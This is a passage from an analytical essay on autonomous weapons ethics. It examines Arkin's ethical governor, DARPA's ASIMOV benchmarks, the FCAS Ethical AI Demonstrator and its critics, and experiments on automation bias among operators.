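| Obligation | "Engage air-defence vehicles in the zone" | The order, which must still be in force |
| Proportionality | Necessity 4; one house in the blast radius, apparently empty | The target's value, the number of people present and the weapon's effects |

The truck passes every check and the drone fires. But a grain lorry would also pass if the recognition software had labelled it "air-defence vehicle" with 97% certainty, because every later step relies on that label. As with the recognition aid, most of the vehicles with that label in the valley could be civilian trucks. The governor might block strikes on some of them because of where they were, but it would have no basis for blocking a strike on one on an open road. *Criticizing Ethics According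 to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies the crucial question about Arkin's design as how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies the situation correctly.

Missing facts are dangerous too, because a prohibition takes effect only when some statement triggers it. If the villagers moved their clinic into the school last week and nobody updated the map, the governor has no statement that the truck is near a clinic, so it permits the attack. Designers could instead require evidence that no clinic is nearby. That would be safer, but the drone might then hardly ever fire, and an air force would be less likely to buy it.

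### Could it behave better than soldiers?

Arkin's defence is that the machine doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the soldiers it replaces. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons to expect this:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when identification is uncertain.
- It can carry sensors that outperform human senses.
- Engineers can leave out fear, anger and frustration.
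- It need not bend new information to fit what it expected. Arkin thinks this human failing contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine more information, from more sources, in less time.
- In a mixed team, it could watch the soldiers and report their crimes.

He supports the comparison with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

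These grim figures are serious evidence against the view that a human in the loop guarantees lawful conduct. But they cover only the human side of the comparison. They also mostly concern cruelty and indifference, whereas the main danger from the drone is misidentification. The fact that it will never kick a prisoner is no reason to think it will mistake fewer lorries for missile launchers than a person would.

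A fairer comparison would give the human the same equipment. An operator at a distant base is in no more danger than the drone, and could use the same radar and intelligence. A robot could also report war crimes without carrying a weapon. The armed robot's remaining advantages, such as speed and freedom from emotion, may be real but are smaller than a comparison with exhausted marines on patrol suggests.

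Arkin's best argument is probably that a drone can be sacrificed. Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot never has to kill civilians in self-defence. In the valley, however, holding fire mainly endangers the aircrew who will fly over later, so the air force must choose between their safety and the lorry drivers' whether or not the drone has a governor.

Arkin also lists motives for killing civilians, such as revenge, punishment and military usefulness, and observes that AI does not have them. The governments and commanders who would draw the kill zones and write the obligations can have these motives, so a governor could do much more to restrain a soldier who breaks good rules than to restrain a commander who writes bad ones.

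Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, dispute that killing without passion is an improvement. They place autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing, and argue that making the process more technical encourages people to devalue those they target and weakens the moral agency of everyone involved. Arkin also worries that long-range technology lets people forget they are killing human beings, but he concludes that the technology needs restraints. If Renic and Schwarz are right, counting civilian deaths per strike could mislead. A governor that halved that number would not reduce total civilian deaths if the army then carried out twice as many strikes.

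Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed, and listed better discrimination between combatants and noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. He also learned little about the Pentagon's plans for it. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that you hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback". A later version of the governor monitored interactions between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

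### What resists encoding

Better sensors would help more with trucks than with people. Suppose one of the truck's crew is lying beside it. He may be repairing the axle, or he may be wounded and out of the fight, in which case attacking him is a crime. Arkin's team included a rule that a wounded or surrendering enemy becomes a noncombatant. The rule is correct, but the software can apply it here only after determining whether the man is wounded, and he may look much the same on camera in both cases.

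Proportionality is even harder to program. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference it requires. Arkin's prototype has a proportionality check, but it only compares an estimate of damage with a limit that people have set. The legal judgement lies in deciding that the truck is a "4" and that a "4" justifies medium damage, and people made both decisions before the drone took off. If the air force cancels its raid at noon, the truck matters much less, but the drone will treat it as a "4" until somebody changes the number.

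The governor therefore works best as a form of prior control, in places where little will change between the human judgement and the shot, and where autonomous weapons were already least troubling.

### Ethics as calculation

Elke Schwarz raises an objection that would hold even if all the inputs were right. Her chapter "Engineering Moral Failure?", in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), starts from Fischer and Ravizza, as the theory of tracking and tracing does. They hold that responsible people see themselves as fair targets for other people's praise and blame. Schwarz infers that morality is a relation between people who are vulnerable to one another. A moral agent must do more than follow rules, and must also reflect on them and struggle with them when they conflict. On her view, software has no place in such relations and doesn't expect anyone to judge it,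 so its output is a different kind of thing from a human decision, even when the two agree.

Schwarz directs much of her criticism at philosophers who would welcome the change, such as Duncan MacIntosh. He suggests that leaving the choice of whom to kill to a machine without a conscience could spare a commander a moral burden. Schwarz replies that he treats the gravity of killing as an obstacle to overcome, when it ought to make people hesitate. She is also wary of spreading responsibility over programmers, officers and machines, and borrows the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's responsibility by inserting technology into a decision. One of her examples is a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for jaywalkers, but prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel.

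Schwarz's argument is weakest if a governor would save lives. If one halved civilian deaths, the survivors would have little reason to mind that no moral agent had made the decision, and a defender of her view would have to explain how many additional deaths are acceptable to keep the decision in human hands. Nobody has demonstrated such a reduction, though. And she is right that passing the governor's checks does not make an attack ethical, since the governor can only apply rules that somebody else chose.

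The objection has much less force against a governor that can only block attacks. If an officer has approved an attack and the governor blocks it because the target is a hospital, it replaces no judgement worth keeping. The most defensible use of Arkin's idea is therefore to use the governor only to veto attacks that humans must also approve. Even this could do some harm, because officers may check less carefully if they expect the governor to catch mistakes.

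### Omand's change of mind

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wants to go much further than a veto. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones, which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations with the machine learning of the time. He said at the Cheltenham Science Festival in June 2026 that he had changed his mind, and explained why in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas.

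The technical reason is the arrival of generative AI and AI agents. Omand does not expect machines to become moral agents, but he thinks people should be able to train them to act within moral constraints. He describes an officer's questions about a strike, such as how many civilians might die and whether there is time to wait, as weighted trade-offs. Commanders could set the weights, and a trained system would look for the best option. Investigators could examine the weights afterwards, which they can't do when a person decides in three seconds under fire. The commander who set the weights would be accountable.

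His other reasons are strategic. Hypersonic missiles and drone swarms may leave no time for a human decision. He says Russia and China have already fielded weapons that use lethal force with no human in the loop, and he sees no realistic prospect of a treaty banning them.

Omand is right that a record of the weights would be useful, but it would explain only part of an attack. Even with a clear policy, such as counting one civilian death as much as five destroyed trucks, the software would have to multiply that weight by its own estimate of civilian deaths, which might leave out a family in the cellar. A system like Omand's would also need absolute prohibitions like Arkin's, because the law forbids aiming at civilians whatever the military advantage.

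Omand's examples don't quite fit the problem that worried him in 2014. A warship facing a drone swarm has only seconds to respond, but its targets are drones over water, and Omand considers the sea ethically easier than a crowded city. The commission's doubts concerned fighting on land. When a drone has been circling a valley for hours, an officer usually has time to look at a picture. Omand gives good reasons to expect more autonomy in air and ship defence, but he reports no test in which an AI system made the difficult judgements required in fighting on land.

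### ASIMOV

DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to create such a test. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, and refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The programme develops benchmarks, not weapons or the algorithms that run them. Crootof, DARPA's former visiting scholar on these issues, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics at all.

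The call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asks contractors to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a weapon is to deal with it. They start from the Pentagon's five principles, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. As in a value hierarchy, they break each principle down into things a tester can observe, such as whether the weapon respects a no-strike list, considers an alternative target or can disengage. They then give the weapon a readiness level for each principle, modelled on the scales that engineers use for new technology. A weapon might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

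Contractors vary the difficulty by building a simulator that generates what a weapon's cameras, infrared sensors, lasers and radar would pick up. They might begin with the air-defence truck alone in a field, then add more vehicles, weaken the data link, change the rules of engagement or let the enemy use decoys. The second phase can include civilians beside the target, enemies who feign protected status, and orders that create dilemmas within the law. DARPA also wants "test ports" that expose the steps before the final output, which could show whether a drone held its fire because it detected a school or because it failed to detect the truck.

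In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors for ASIMOV: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. Deane-Peter Baker leads the Australian university's work with psychologists, engineers and others at Arizona State. He hopes to replace general debate about autonomous weapons with a way of evaluating particular ones, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. DARPA's budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million in 2025, The New Republic reported. A philosopher from a rejected team found it absurd to pay Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons it would make.

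Arms makers have a conflict of interest because they benefit from a test their own products can pass. DARPA partly guards against this by having a separate government team evaluate the benchmarks and by requiring contractors to show interim versions to a panel of outside technical experts at least twice a year. It also intends to make the finished tools public.

ASIMOV also has an ELSI group. Its members help to define the test conditions, advise the contractors on how to break down the values, and review how the algorithms perform. DARPA commits to reviewing their input but not to following it. The group is supposed to bring in views from outside "military operational values", which DARPA defines as the principles that guide military personnel during operations. Those outside views could matter a great deal because adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of the programme. A weapon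 could score well by carrying out a bad order unless someone insists on scenarios in which it should refuse.

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. "Coverage", the share of situations that a benchmark can measure accurately, should rise from 80% in the first phase to 95% in the second. "Repeatability", the share of slightly varied trials in which the benchmark returns the correct level, should rise from 68% to 95%. "Compactness", for which DARPA had not yet set a target, measures how far contractors can reduce the number of inputs while keeping most of the coverage. Cutting 100 inputs to 40 would give a score of 2.5.

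These figures are less objective than they look, because somebody must first decide which ethical level is correct. If that person is wrong, a highly repeatable benchmark will reliably reproduce the mistake. A test of tracking needs repeatability, but it must also show whether the weapon's behaviour changes when a child enters the scene.

DARPA planned two twelve-month phases, the second optional. If work began when the agency announced the contracts, both phases would finish around December 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's official page, describes the programme's aims but gives no results. T. J. Klausutis, the programme manager, said at the start that DARPA did not know whether the task was possible.

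Peter Asaro told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by learning from poor decisions over a lifetime. That may well be true of character, but a benchmark can be useful without measuring it. A test that revealed a drone attacking ambulances in one run out of fifty would be worth having.

### What a good score would mean for control

If the drone reached the top level on all five principles, that would be decent evidence that it handles many difficult simulated cases as the benchmark's designers think it should. A commander who knew which cases these were would understand the weapon better, which tracing requires, and lawyers could use the results in a weapons review.

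A test result from a simulated valley would be much weaker evidence of how the weapon would behave in a real one. DARPA accepts that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce real sensors, and says it wants to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they recognise objects. Separating the two helps engineers locate a fault, but it also risks repeating the central weakness of Arkin's governor. A drone could mistake a grain lorry for an air-defence truck, follow every rule from then on, and still kill the driver. DARPA lists the accuracy of target identification among the things contractors might measure, so a buyer should check whether the final score includes it.

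A high score is also weak evidence of human control, because ASIMOV tests algorithms without their operators, and a test of tracking would have to include them. The test could show that a drone stops when a new order arrives, but not whether an officer would notice in time that a new order was necessary. A high score might also lead a military to reduce human control. DARPA expects quantitative standards to be critical to wider acceptance of autonomy, and a military with a top-scoring drone could cite the score as a reason to stop requiring an officer to approve each attack.

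## The Future Combat Air System: an ethics-by-design demonstrator examined

ASIMOV tests algorithms without their operators, whereas German engineers on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) started with the operator. In their simulator, the Ethical AI Demonstrator (E-AID), a person looks at the output of targeting software and has to decide whether to believe it. The developers and their advisers published minutes, slides and pictures of the screen, so outsiders can examine this case much more closely than most weapons projects.

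Germany and France began FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned for its crewed fighter, drones and data network to enter service from about 2040. In June 2026 Germany and France gave up the joint fighter, as Rinke reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (2026). The work on ethics had begun almost seven years earlier.

### The expert group

In 2019, Airbus Defence and Space, the lead German contractor, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up an expert group on the responsible use of technology in FCAS. Its founders were Florian Keisinger of Airbus and Wolfgang Koch, the chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE. In their founding statement, they promise two meetings a year, published results and members who answer only to their consciences. They also call FCAS the first major German defence project to have a debate about responsible use alongside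 it from the beginning.

The group's home page, FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, lists a fairly mixed panel of 16 experts, including a novelist, a theologian, a foreign ministry official and several security researchers, one of whom, Frank Sauer, has studied the campaign against "killer robots". Three of the 16 work for Airbus, including Keisinger, whose job title is "Campaign Manager FCAS". Airbus put him in charge of the panel, so critics could reasonably suspect the panel of being part of the campaign.

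The group could "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails, according to Shephard Media's *Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE form panel on responsible tech use*. The founders' statement does not oblige Airbus or the German government to accept the group's proposals or explain why they rejected them. The group was also almost entirely German. Its members heard in October 2020 that the engineers had no official exchange on ethics with France or Spain, according to FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020). A Spanish colonel joined the group a year later. A French company building part of the network would have had little reason to follow a German panel's guard rails.

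The discussions were substantive, though. At the October 2020 meeting, Sarah Spiekermann, whose review of value sensitive design found few complete projects, asked whether FCAS was about protection or power. Others replied that it needed both. Some participants doubted that her method would produce anything better than the lists of values that companies already publish.

The most useful objection came in April 2021, after Airbus engineers had applied a European Commission checklist of 131 questions about trustworthy AI to several possible uses of AI in FCAS. According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), a participant pointed out that the questions would suit Facebook just as well and that nobody could derive ethics by design from them. The participant said the group should instead study particular uses in detail with the pilots and give the engineers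 clear requirements. At the same meeting, the developers presented a first sketch of E-AID, and the group decided to have it built.

### Three tasks for the engineers

Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, sets engineers three tasks:

1. Design the automation so that people can master each situation mentally and emotionally.
2. Identify technical design principles that make it easier to use AI responsibly in defence.
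3. Guarantee that human decision makers always have full superiority of information, decision-making and options of action.

Researchers could test the first task by measuring how operators perform under stress. The second is a research programme. No engineer can guarantee the third, since an enemy can deprive the operator of information by covering a target with a tarpaulin. A testable version would be much more modest. It might, for example, require that the operator can open the original picture within a second and cancel an order at any time before the weapon strikes. Koch himself writes that the time for human involvement keeps shrinking and that engineers can explain the software's output only to a limited extent.

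Koch also wants to replace the usual talk of humans in or on the loop with what he calls "accountable responsibility". The design must guarantee that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible, but he accepts that a fully automated weapon on an uncrewed aircraft may still be justifiable, or even necessary. This is a weaker demand than tracing, which requires the responsible person to understand what the system can do. An officer who signed off the software a year ago would meet Koch's requirement. But elsewhere in the paper he asks for more than a signature, writing that soldiers should not confirm a recommendation simply because they trust the system.

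### The truck on the screen

Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and a small company, DMI Solutions, to build the demonstrator. They hoped to lay the foundations for the future certification and "ethical approval" of FCAS, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. Koch, who helped to found the panel and wrote the principles, was also chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE. This overlap made it easier to get things done, but it left nobody in an obvious position to say so if the demonstrator failed.

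The scenario closely resembles the search for the air-defence truck in the valley. A drone flies ahead of the main force to look for the SA-22 Greyhound, a Russian air-defence system also known as the Pantsir-S1, which is a heavy four-axle truck with twelve missiles, two double-barrelled cannons and a radar. According to the slides in FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), its crew can have it ready to fire in about five minutes, and it can then shoot four to six seconds after acquiring a target. The slides also explain that it is hard to recognise because many civilian and friendly military trucks have four axles, the crew can cover the weapons, and the United Arab Emirates mounts the system on German trucks.

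The first mock-up labelled one vehicle "SA22 (83%)" and marked its radar and cannon. It also had a line for the rules of engagement and three choices: engage, ignore or review. A later version had green ticks beside the rules of engagement and "SIGINT" (intelligence from intercepted signals), and buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate".

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) describes a working version. The operator watches a video of military vehicles amid civilian infrastructure and confirms each detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation. This version no longer has an "Engage" button, so the operator decides what each vehicle is but does not make the harder decision about whether to attack it.

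The system produces this display in several steps:

- Airbus's pilot-training software generates the video, so everything the drone "sees" is synthetic.
- A neural network extracts features from the image, and a second program uses them to sort objects into classes. Both belong to Airbus, which supplied them to the demonstrator's builders as a black box.
- Because the builders could not look inside, they used a method called LIME. It makes many altered copies of a picture, for instance with patches hidden, and observes how the recogniser's score changes.
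- LIME then fits a simple model to these changes and colours the parts of the picture that mattered most.

The coloured picture, or heatmap, therefore comes from a second model that approximates the first one for a single image. It can be very informative when the recogniser has gone badly wrong. For example, if it highlights the road surface instead of the truck, the operator has a good reason to reject the label. But the label may still be wrong when the heatmap highlights the radar, because the "radar" could be building machinery.

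The other parts of the display are also easy to overrate. Koch refers to a military reporting scale on which below 30% is "possibly", 30 to 90% is "likely" and above 90% is "probable". On this scale, an 83% detection is only "likely", which sounds much less certain than a number beside a green tick.

The tick can cover only the rules that a program can check, and Koch accepts that a program cannot check proportionality. An operator in a hurry may still read the tick as "lawful". Koch also warns that a numerical threshold could amount to accepting attacks on two civilians in every hundred. He expects such an assistant to begin with the simple rules and take over more as operators come to understand and trust it. Measured error rates would be a better reason than trust to hand over a rule, since people can come to trust a system that has avoided errors only by luck.

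### No published trial

Koch planned for users to search for enemy vehicles both with and without AI support, so that the developers could compare the two. Testing a claim about human control requires roughly this experiment. The interface that Osswald and colleagues describe also collects users' reactions. Koch and Grohs's slides for a March 2023 meeting, *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, list two versions of the simulator and a plan to put it in a laboratory where the German air force could give feedback.

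The developers have published no results from any of this. Neither their papers nor the group's minutes give the number of users, the number of wrong labels they rejected or the time they took. The data may well exist, and outsiders would learn more about E-AID from even a simple published count of right and wrong decisions than from the principles behind it.

There is better evidence that the project revealed a problem early (Claim 1). The first sketch gave the operator 30 seconds for a decision. At the April 2021 meeting, somebody objected that this was very unrealistic in an aircraft, where decisions usually take three to five seconds. This warning came almost two decades before the planned aircraft would fly, but it arose from a discussion of slides, before anyone had built the simulator. It also seems to have had little effect on the simulator, since Osswald and colleagues describe a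 video that the user plays back and mention no time limit.

The project did less well at turning values into requirements that a system can fail (Claim 2). In October 2022 the members were still asking which decisions an AI may make at all, and how it should hand over to a human when in doubt, according to FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022). Five months later they discussed the first question again, and heard why IEEE 7000, the standard they had hoped to use, might not fully apply to FCAS (FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023)). The group deserves credit for not pretending to have answered these difficult questions, but engineers could not build a system to requirements that were still undecided. Koch and Grohs end their timeline with a new technology roadmap, due in July 2023, and ask whether it will implement the group's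 insights.

### Check the software or trust it

Jens Hälterlein, who has developed the main critique of E-AID with Jutta Weber, sets it out in his chapter in Bächle and Bareis. I​ts core is a dilemma about speed, which one can reconstruct as follows:

1. FCAS needs AI because its opponents will act faster than unaided people can.
2. If operators use the available checks on most of the objects, they lose the speed that justified the AI.
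3. If they skip the checks, they have to trust the software, and there is no reason to think that it makes fewer mistakes than the software in other weapons.
4. Even operators who do check may not understand the result.
5. It is therefore inappropriate to hold operators fully accountable for lethal errors.

The developers themselves assert the first premise. The third is hard to dispute as long as nobody publishes error rates for the recogniser.

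To support the fourth, Hälterlein points out that the marks around the radar and cannon don't show how the software identified the object as a radar, or why a radar and a cannon make the vehicle an SA-22 and not something else. Access to the code and training data would not help a soldier much, and even experts can't follow the workings of a neural network in detail.

This sets the standard too high. An operator can catch the software's mistakes without knowing how it recognises a radar, just as a doctor can reject an implausible blood test without knowing how the laboratory's machine works. The heatmap should be judged by whether operators who have it reject more wrong labels, and fewer right ones, than operators without it. Neither Hälterlein nor the developers have shown whether they do, although the developers have a simulator in which they could test it.

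Hälterlein's point about the choice of scene is stronger. The screenshot he examines contains only two vehicles, with scores of 83% and 79%. On a busy street, the software would have to select which vehicles to highlight, and someone would have to set the threshold. He calls any threshold arbitrary, which goes a little far, since one can justify a threshold by comparing the harm from false detections with the harm from missed ones. But he is right that the threshold affects how many mistakes reach the operator, and what kind.

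### Two hundred vehicles

Suppose the drone films 200 vehicles, of which 10 are SA-22s (all the numbers here are invented). The software's sensitivity is the share of SA-22s it flags, and its specificity is the share of other vehicles it does not flag.

With a permissive threshold, sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. On average the software flags 9.5 of the 10 SA-22s and 9.5 of the 190 other vehicles, so about half of its 19 flags are wrong. With a strict threshold, sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity rises to 99%, so the software flags on average 8 SA-22s and 1.9 other vehicles.

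| | Permissive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 95% and 95% | 80% and 99% |
| Vehicles flagged | 19 | about 10 |
| Wrong flags | 9 or 10 | about 2 |
| SA-22s missed | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Review at 20 seconds per flag | 6 min 20 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Review at 60 seconds per flag | 19 min | 10 min |

Checking every flag is about ten times as fast as searching without software, even with the permissive threshold. A person who looked at all 200 vehicles would need 67 minutes at 20 seconds each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes at 60 seconds each. Hälterlein's second premise is therefore too strong for an analyst in a ground station, who can examine every flag and still keep most of the benefit of automation.

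It is much more convincing for a pilot. At five seconds per flag, the pilot would get through 19 flags in about a minute and a half, but five seconds is hardly enough to open a magnified picture, study a heatmap and compare the sensors. An SA-22 that has just parked could also be ready to fire before an operator had spent 20 seconds on each of the 19 flags. With the strict threshold, the operator would finish the same review in time but would leave two SA-22s unexamined. To find them, the operator would have to go through the 190 unflagged vehicles, which would take more than an hour.

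The operator's own accuracy matters too. Suppose, generously, that operators catch four out of five wrong flags and never reject a real SA-22. With the permissive threshold, they would approve 9.5 SA-22s and 1.9 other vehicles. If the air force used the strict threshold and approved every flag without looking, it would attack 8 SA-22s and the same 1.9 other vehicles. Using the permissive threshold with operator review would therefore mean attacking one or two more SA-22s, but it would not save any lorry drivers.

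An air force that wanted to protect the drivers could combine the strict threshold with the review. That would reduce the wrong approvals to about 0.4, but two SA-22s would still threaten its aircraft. The air force could truthfully report that "a human checked every target" after either review, although one lets through almost five times as many civilian vehicles as the other. Operators may also catch far fewer than four in five, since automation bias makes people slow to question a flag.

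### The developers' replies

The developers have never answered Hälterlein point by point, but they have responded to most of his concerns somewhere.

Their best reply came in the April 2021 discussion, right after the objection about the 30 seconds. Participants argued that the designers' task is to give the operator more time. Radar aircraft and ground stations could find the vehicles earlier, and the software could do most of the flying and sort large numbers of objects, leaving the crew free to concentrate on the doubtful cases.

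If this works, speed and checking conflict much less, because the time saved on searching and flying is used for judgement. But somebody has to reserve that time, since a commander could instead use it to attack more targets. An early picture of a truck may also be out of date when the weapon arrives. The group could have proposed a minimum time per decision as a testable requirement, but its published minutes contain no such figure.

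Ansgar Rieks, a retired German air force general, makes a broader argument in *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, an interview with Koch in Ethics and Armed Forces. He thinks people can stay in the loop only with the help of AI, because without it they could not keep up. In his view, an army that gave up AI might behave perfectly responsibly and lose every conflict. This is a serious argument against banning AI from weapons, but it doesn't show that the person in the loop can recognise a wrong label. Even if FCAS needs AI, it still matters how many mislabelled lorries its operators would approve.

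Rieks also reports that the German air force has successfully tested AI in operational planning, and that the operators said they would always have made the same choice as the software. He was not entirely reassured, because an adviser that always agrees is of little use. The result is also weak evidence that the software was right, because people who have seen a recommendation may easily believe they would have thought of it themselves.

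Koch concedes that the software will always be something of a black box and that explainable AI can at best turn it into a "gray box". He compares the operator to a hunter who doesn't know what goes on inside a hunting dog but knows from experience how to use it.

The comparison is a good answer to the demand for full understanding, but it also shows that the operator would need experience of the software's mistakes. The hunter soon learns whether the dog has found a duck. An operator who confirms a target from a long way off may never learn that it was a grain lorry, and so can't learn when the software tends to be wrong. An update could also change how the software behaves overnight. E-AID could give operators some of this experience if it showed them plenty of mistakes and told them afterwards which ones they had missed. Koch does say he wants E-AID to show soldiers what AI can't do and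 how an enemy can disrupt it.

Rieks insists that a human must always be able to override the machine, and that the machine should show a confidence level for its advice. Yet he also describes the operator's position as lose-lose. An operator who follows bad advice will be blamed for trusting the system, and one who rejects good advice will be blamed for ignoring an excellent tool. He mentions the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, against what the machine would probably have advised, and the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which he says the anti-collision systems would have prevented if a controller had not intervened. The general's view is close to that of his critics here, since the right to override is of limited use to an operator who can't tell whether the machine's advice is good.

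The group was less careful about past systems. In both October 2022 and March 2023, participants cited the Patriot as a system that had used automation for 30 years without raising significant issues. Hälterlein points out that Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq War, killing three aircrew, and that researchers have linked these errors to automation bias. An ethics panel examining how operators respond to automated targeting should have treated the Patriot as a warning.

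Koch's most effective defence may be his description of E-AID as an "Ethical AI Requirement Definator", a tool for discovering what the air force, researchers and industry need to pay attention to. Such a tool doesn't have to prove that operators keep control. But the guarantee of full human superiority in his third task is a much bigger promise, and critics are entitled to judge the project by that promise too.

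Hälterlein concludes, much more radically, that E-AID lets soldiers learn by experience that individual responsibility is impossible with such a system. The German army expects its soldiers to act on their consciences, so he asks whether a conscientious soldier should refuse to press either "Confirm" or "Reject". But he bases this conclusion on a screenshot and research on other systems, without observing anyone use the demonstrator. Responsibility looks quite possible for an analyst who has half an hour to assess 20 vehicles, though a pilot with five seconds and a screen full of flags might well act most responsibly by refusing to decide.

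### After the joint fighter

An industrial dispute, not the panel's questions, ended the fighter project. Dassault Aviation and Airbus could not agree on how to build the aircraft together, and two mediators appointed in March 2026 failed to rescue the project, according to Daily Sabah's *France, Germany scrap joint fighter jet project amid industry dispute*. A German official said that the core of FCAS would continue as a European "nervous system" linking aircraft, drones and other equipment. Software like E-AID's recogniser matters most for this part of FCAS, so the problem of checking its output remains.

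It may even make the problem harder. Fraunhofer's older project page, *Future Combat Air System*, says humans will remain the decision makers, partly because a crewed fighter is at the centre of the system. Rieks argued similarly in 2024 that an experienced pilot on the scene remains crucial because an enemy can cut the data link to a drone. But Chancellor Friedrich Merz has publicly questioned whether Germany will still need a new crewed fighter by the time one enters service, according to Fox News' *Europe's $116B fighter jet 'failure' raises fresh doubts about ability to defend* (2026). If the drones fly without a crewed fighter, the human will probably be at the other end of a data link that an enemy can cut. The designers would then have to decide what a drone does with a flagged vehicle when no human can respond.

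It is less clear whether the expert group still meets. In 2024, Koch described its work in the present tense and said that it was looking for ways to defuse dilemmas in the phases when people decide and act. But the newest minutes on its home page are from March 2023. The group may have continued to meet without publishing its discussions there.

Fraunhofer now also has an undated page called *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*, which presents FACT as a continuation of earlier research on future air combat systems but doesn't mention FCAS or explain the new name. Koch and Grohs were already expecting a "Future Aerial Technology" roadmap in 2023, so the change may have begun well before the joint fighter project collapsed. The collapse would still be an obvious reason to give the continuing research a name that wasn't tied to the fighter.

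FACT keeps the old aim of "ethical and legal compliance by design" and the view that responsibility requires more than a human in the loop. But where Fraunhofer called the participation of society as a whole crucial on the older page and promised to publish the group's debates, on the new page it mentions research institutions, government agencies and "other partners", and does not promise to publish anything.

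## Experiments on whether operators keep control

The developers of E-AID have not published how many wrong labels its users caught, but psychologists have counted users' mistakes with other automated systems for decades. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed many of the older studies and described two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a grain lorry that the software labelled an air-defence truck. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. In targeting, this usually means missing a threat, but it could also kill civilians if an officer assumed that no clinic stood near the target because the software had not marked one.

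Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias among experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. The finding about teams weakens the case for requiring a second officer's approval as a safeguard. Two officers who each missed a quarter of the software's mistakes would both miss only about 6% of them if their misses were independent, but officers who look at the same label on the same screen will probably miss many of the same mistakes. A second officer would help more if he or she saw something different, such as the raw video without the label.

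The review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training could still be useful to an army if it reduced the resulting errors, for example by half.

### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on soldiers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each cadet saw ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. The cadet gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its advice was right.

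The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Kahn and colleagues measured errors on the five easier aircraft, where people could see enough to work out the right answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and performance in practice. These rates include people who had already given the wrong answer and so couldn't switch to it, which means the rates must have been higher among people who were right at first.

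This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. There are other possible explanations. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice, while the civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this, but it can't adjust for everything that distinguishes people who get into West Point. In the same model, a person's background in AI had no significant effect, though one would expect it to matter if lessons about AI had made the difference. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys, so the cadets had had much more opportunity to see a machine make confident mistakes.

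The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made hardly any difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Relying on the description was sensible and would help the cadets if test results were reported honestly, but it would lead them to trust a system too much if its supplier exaggerated the results.

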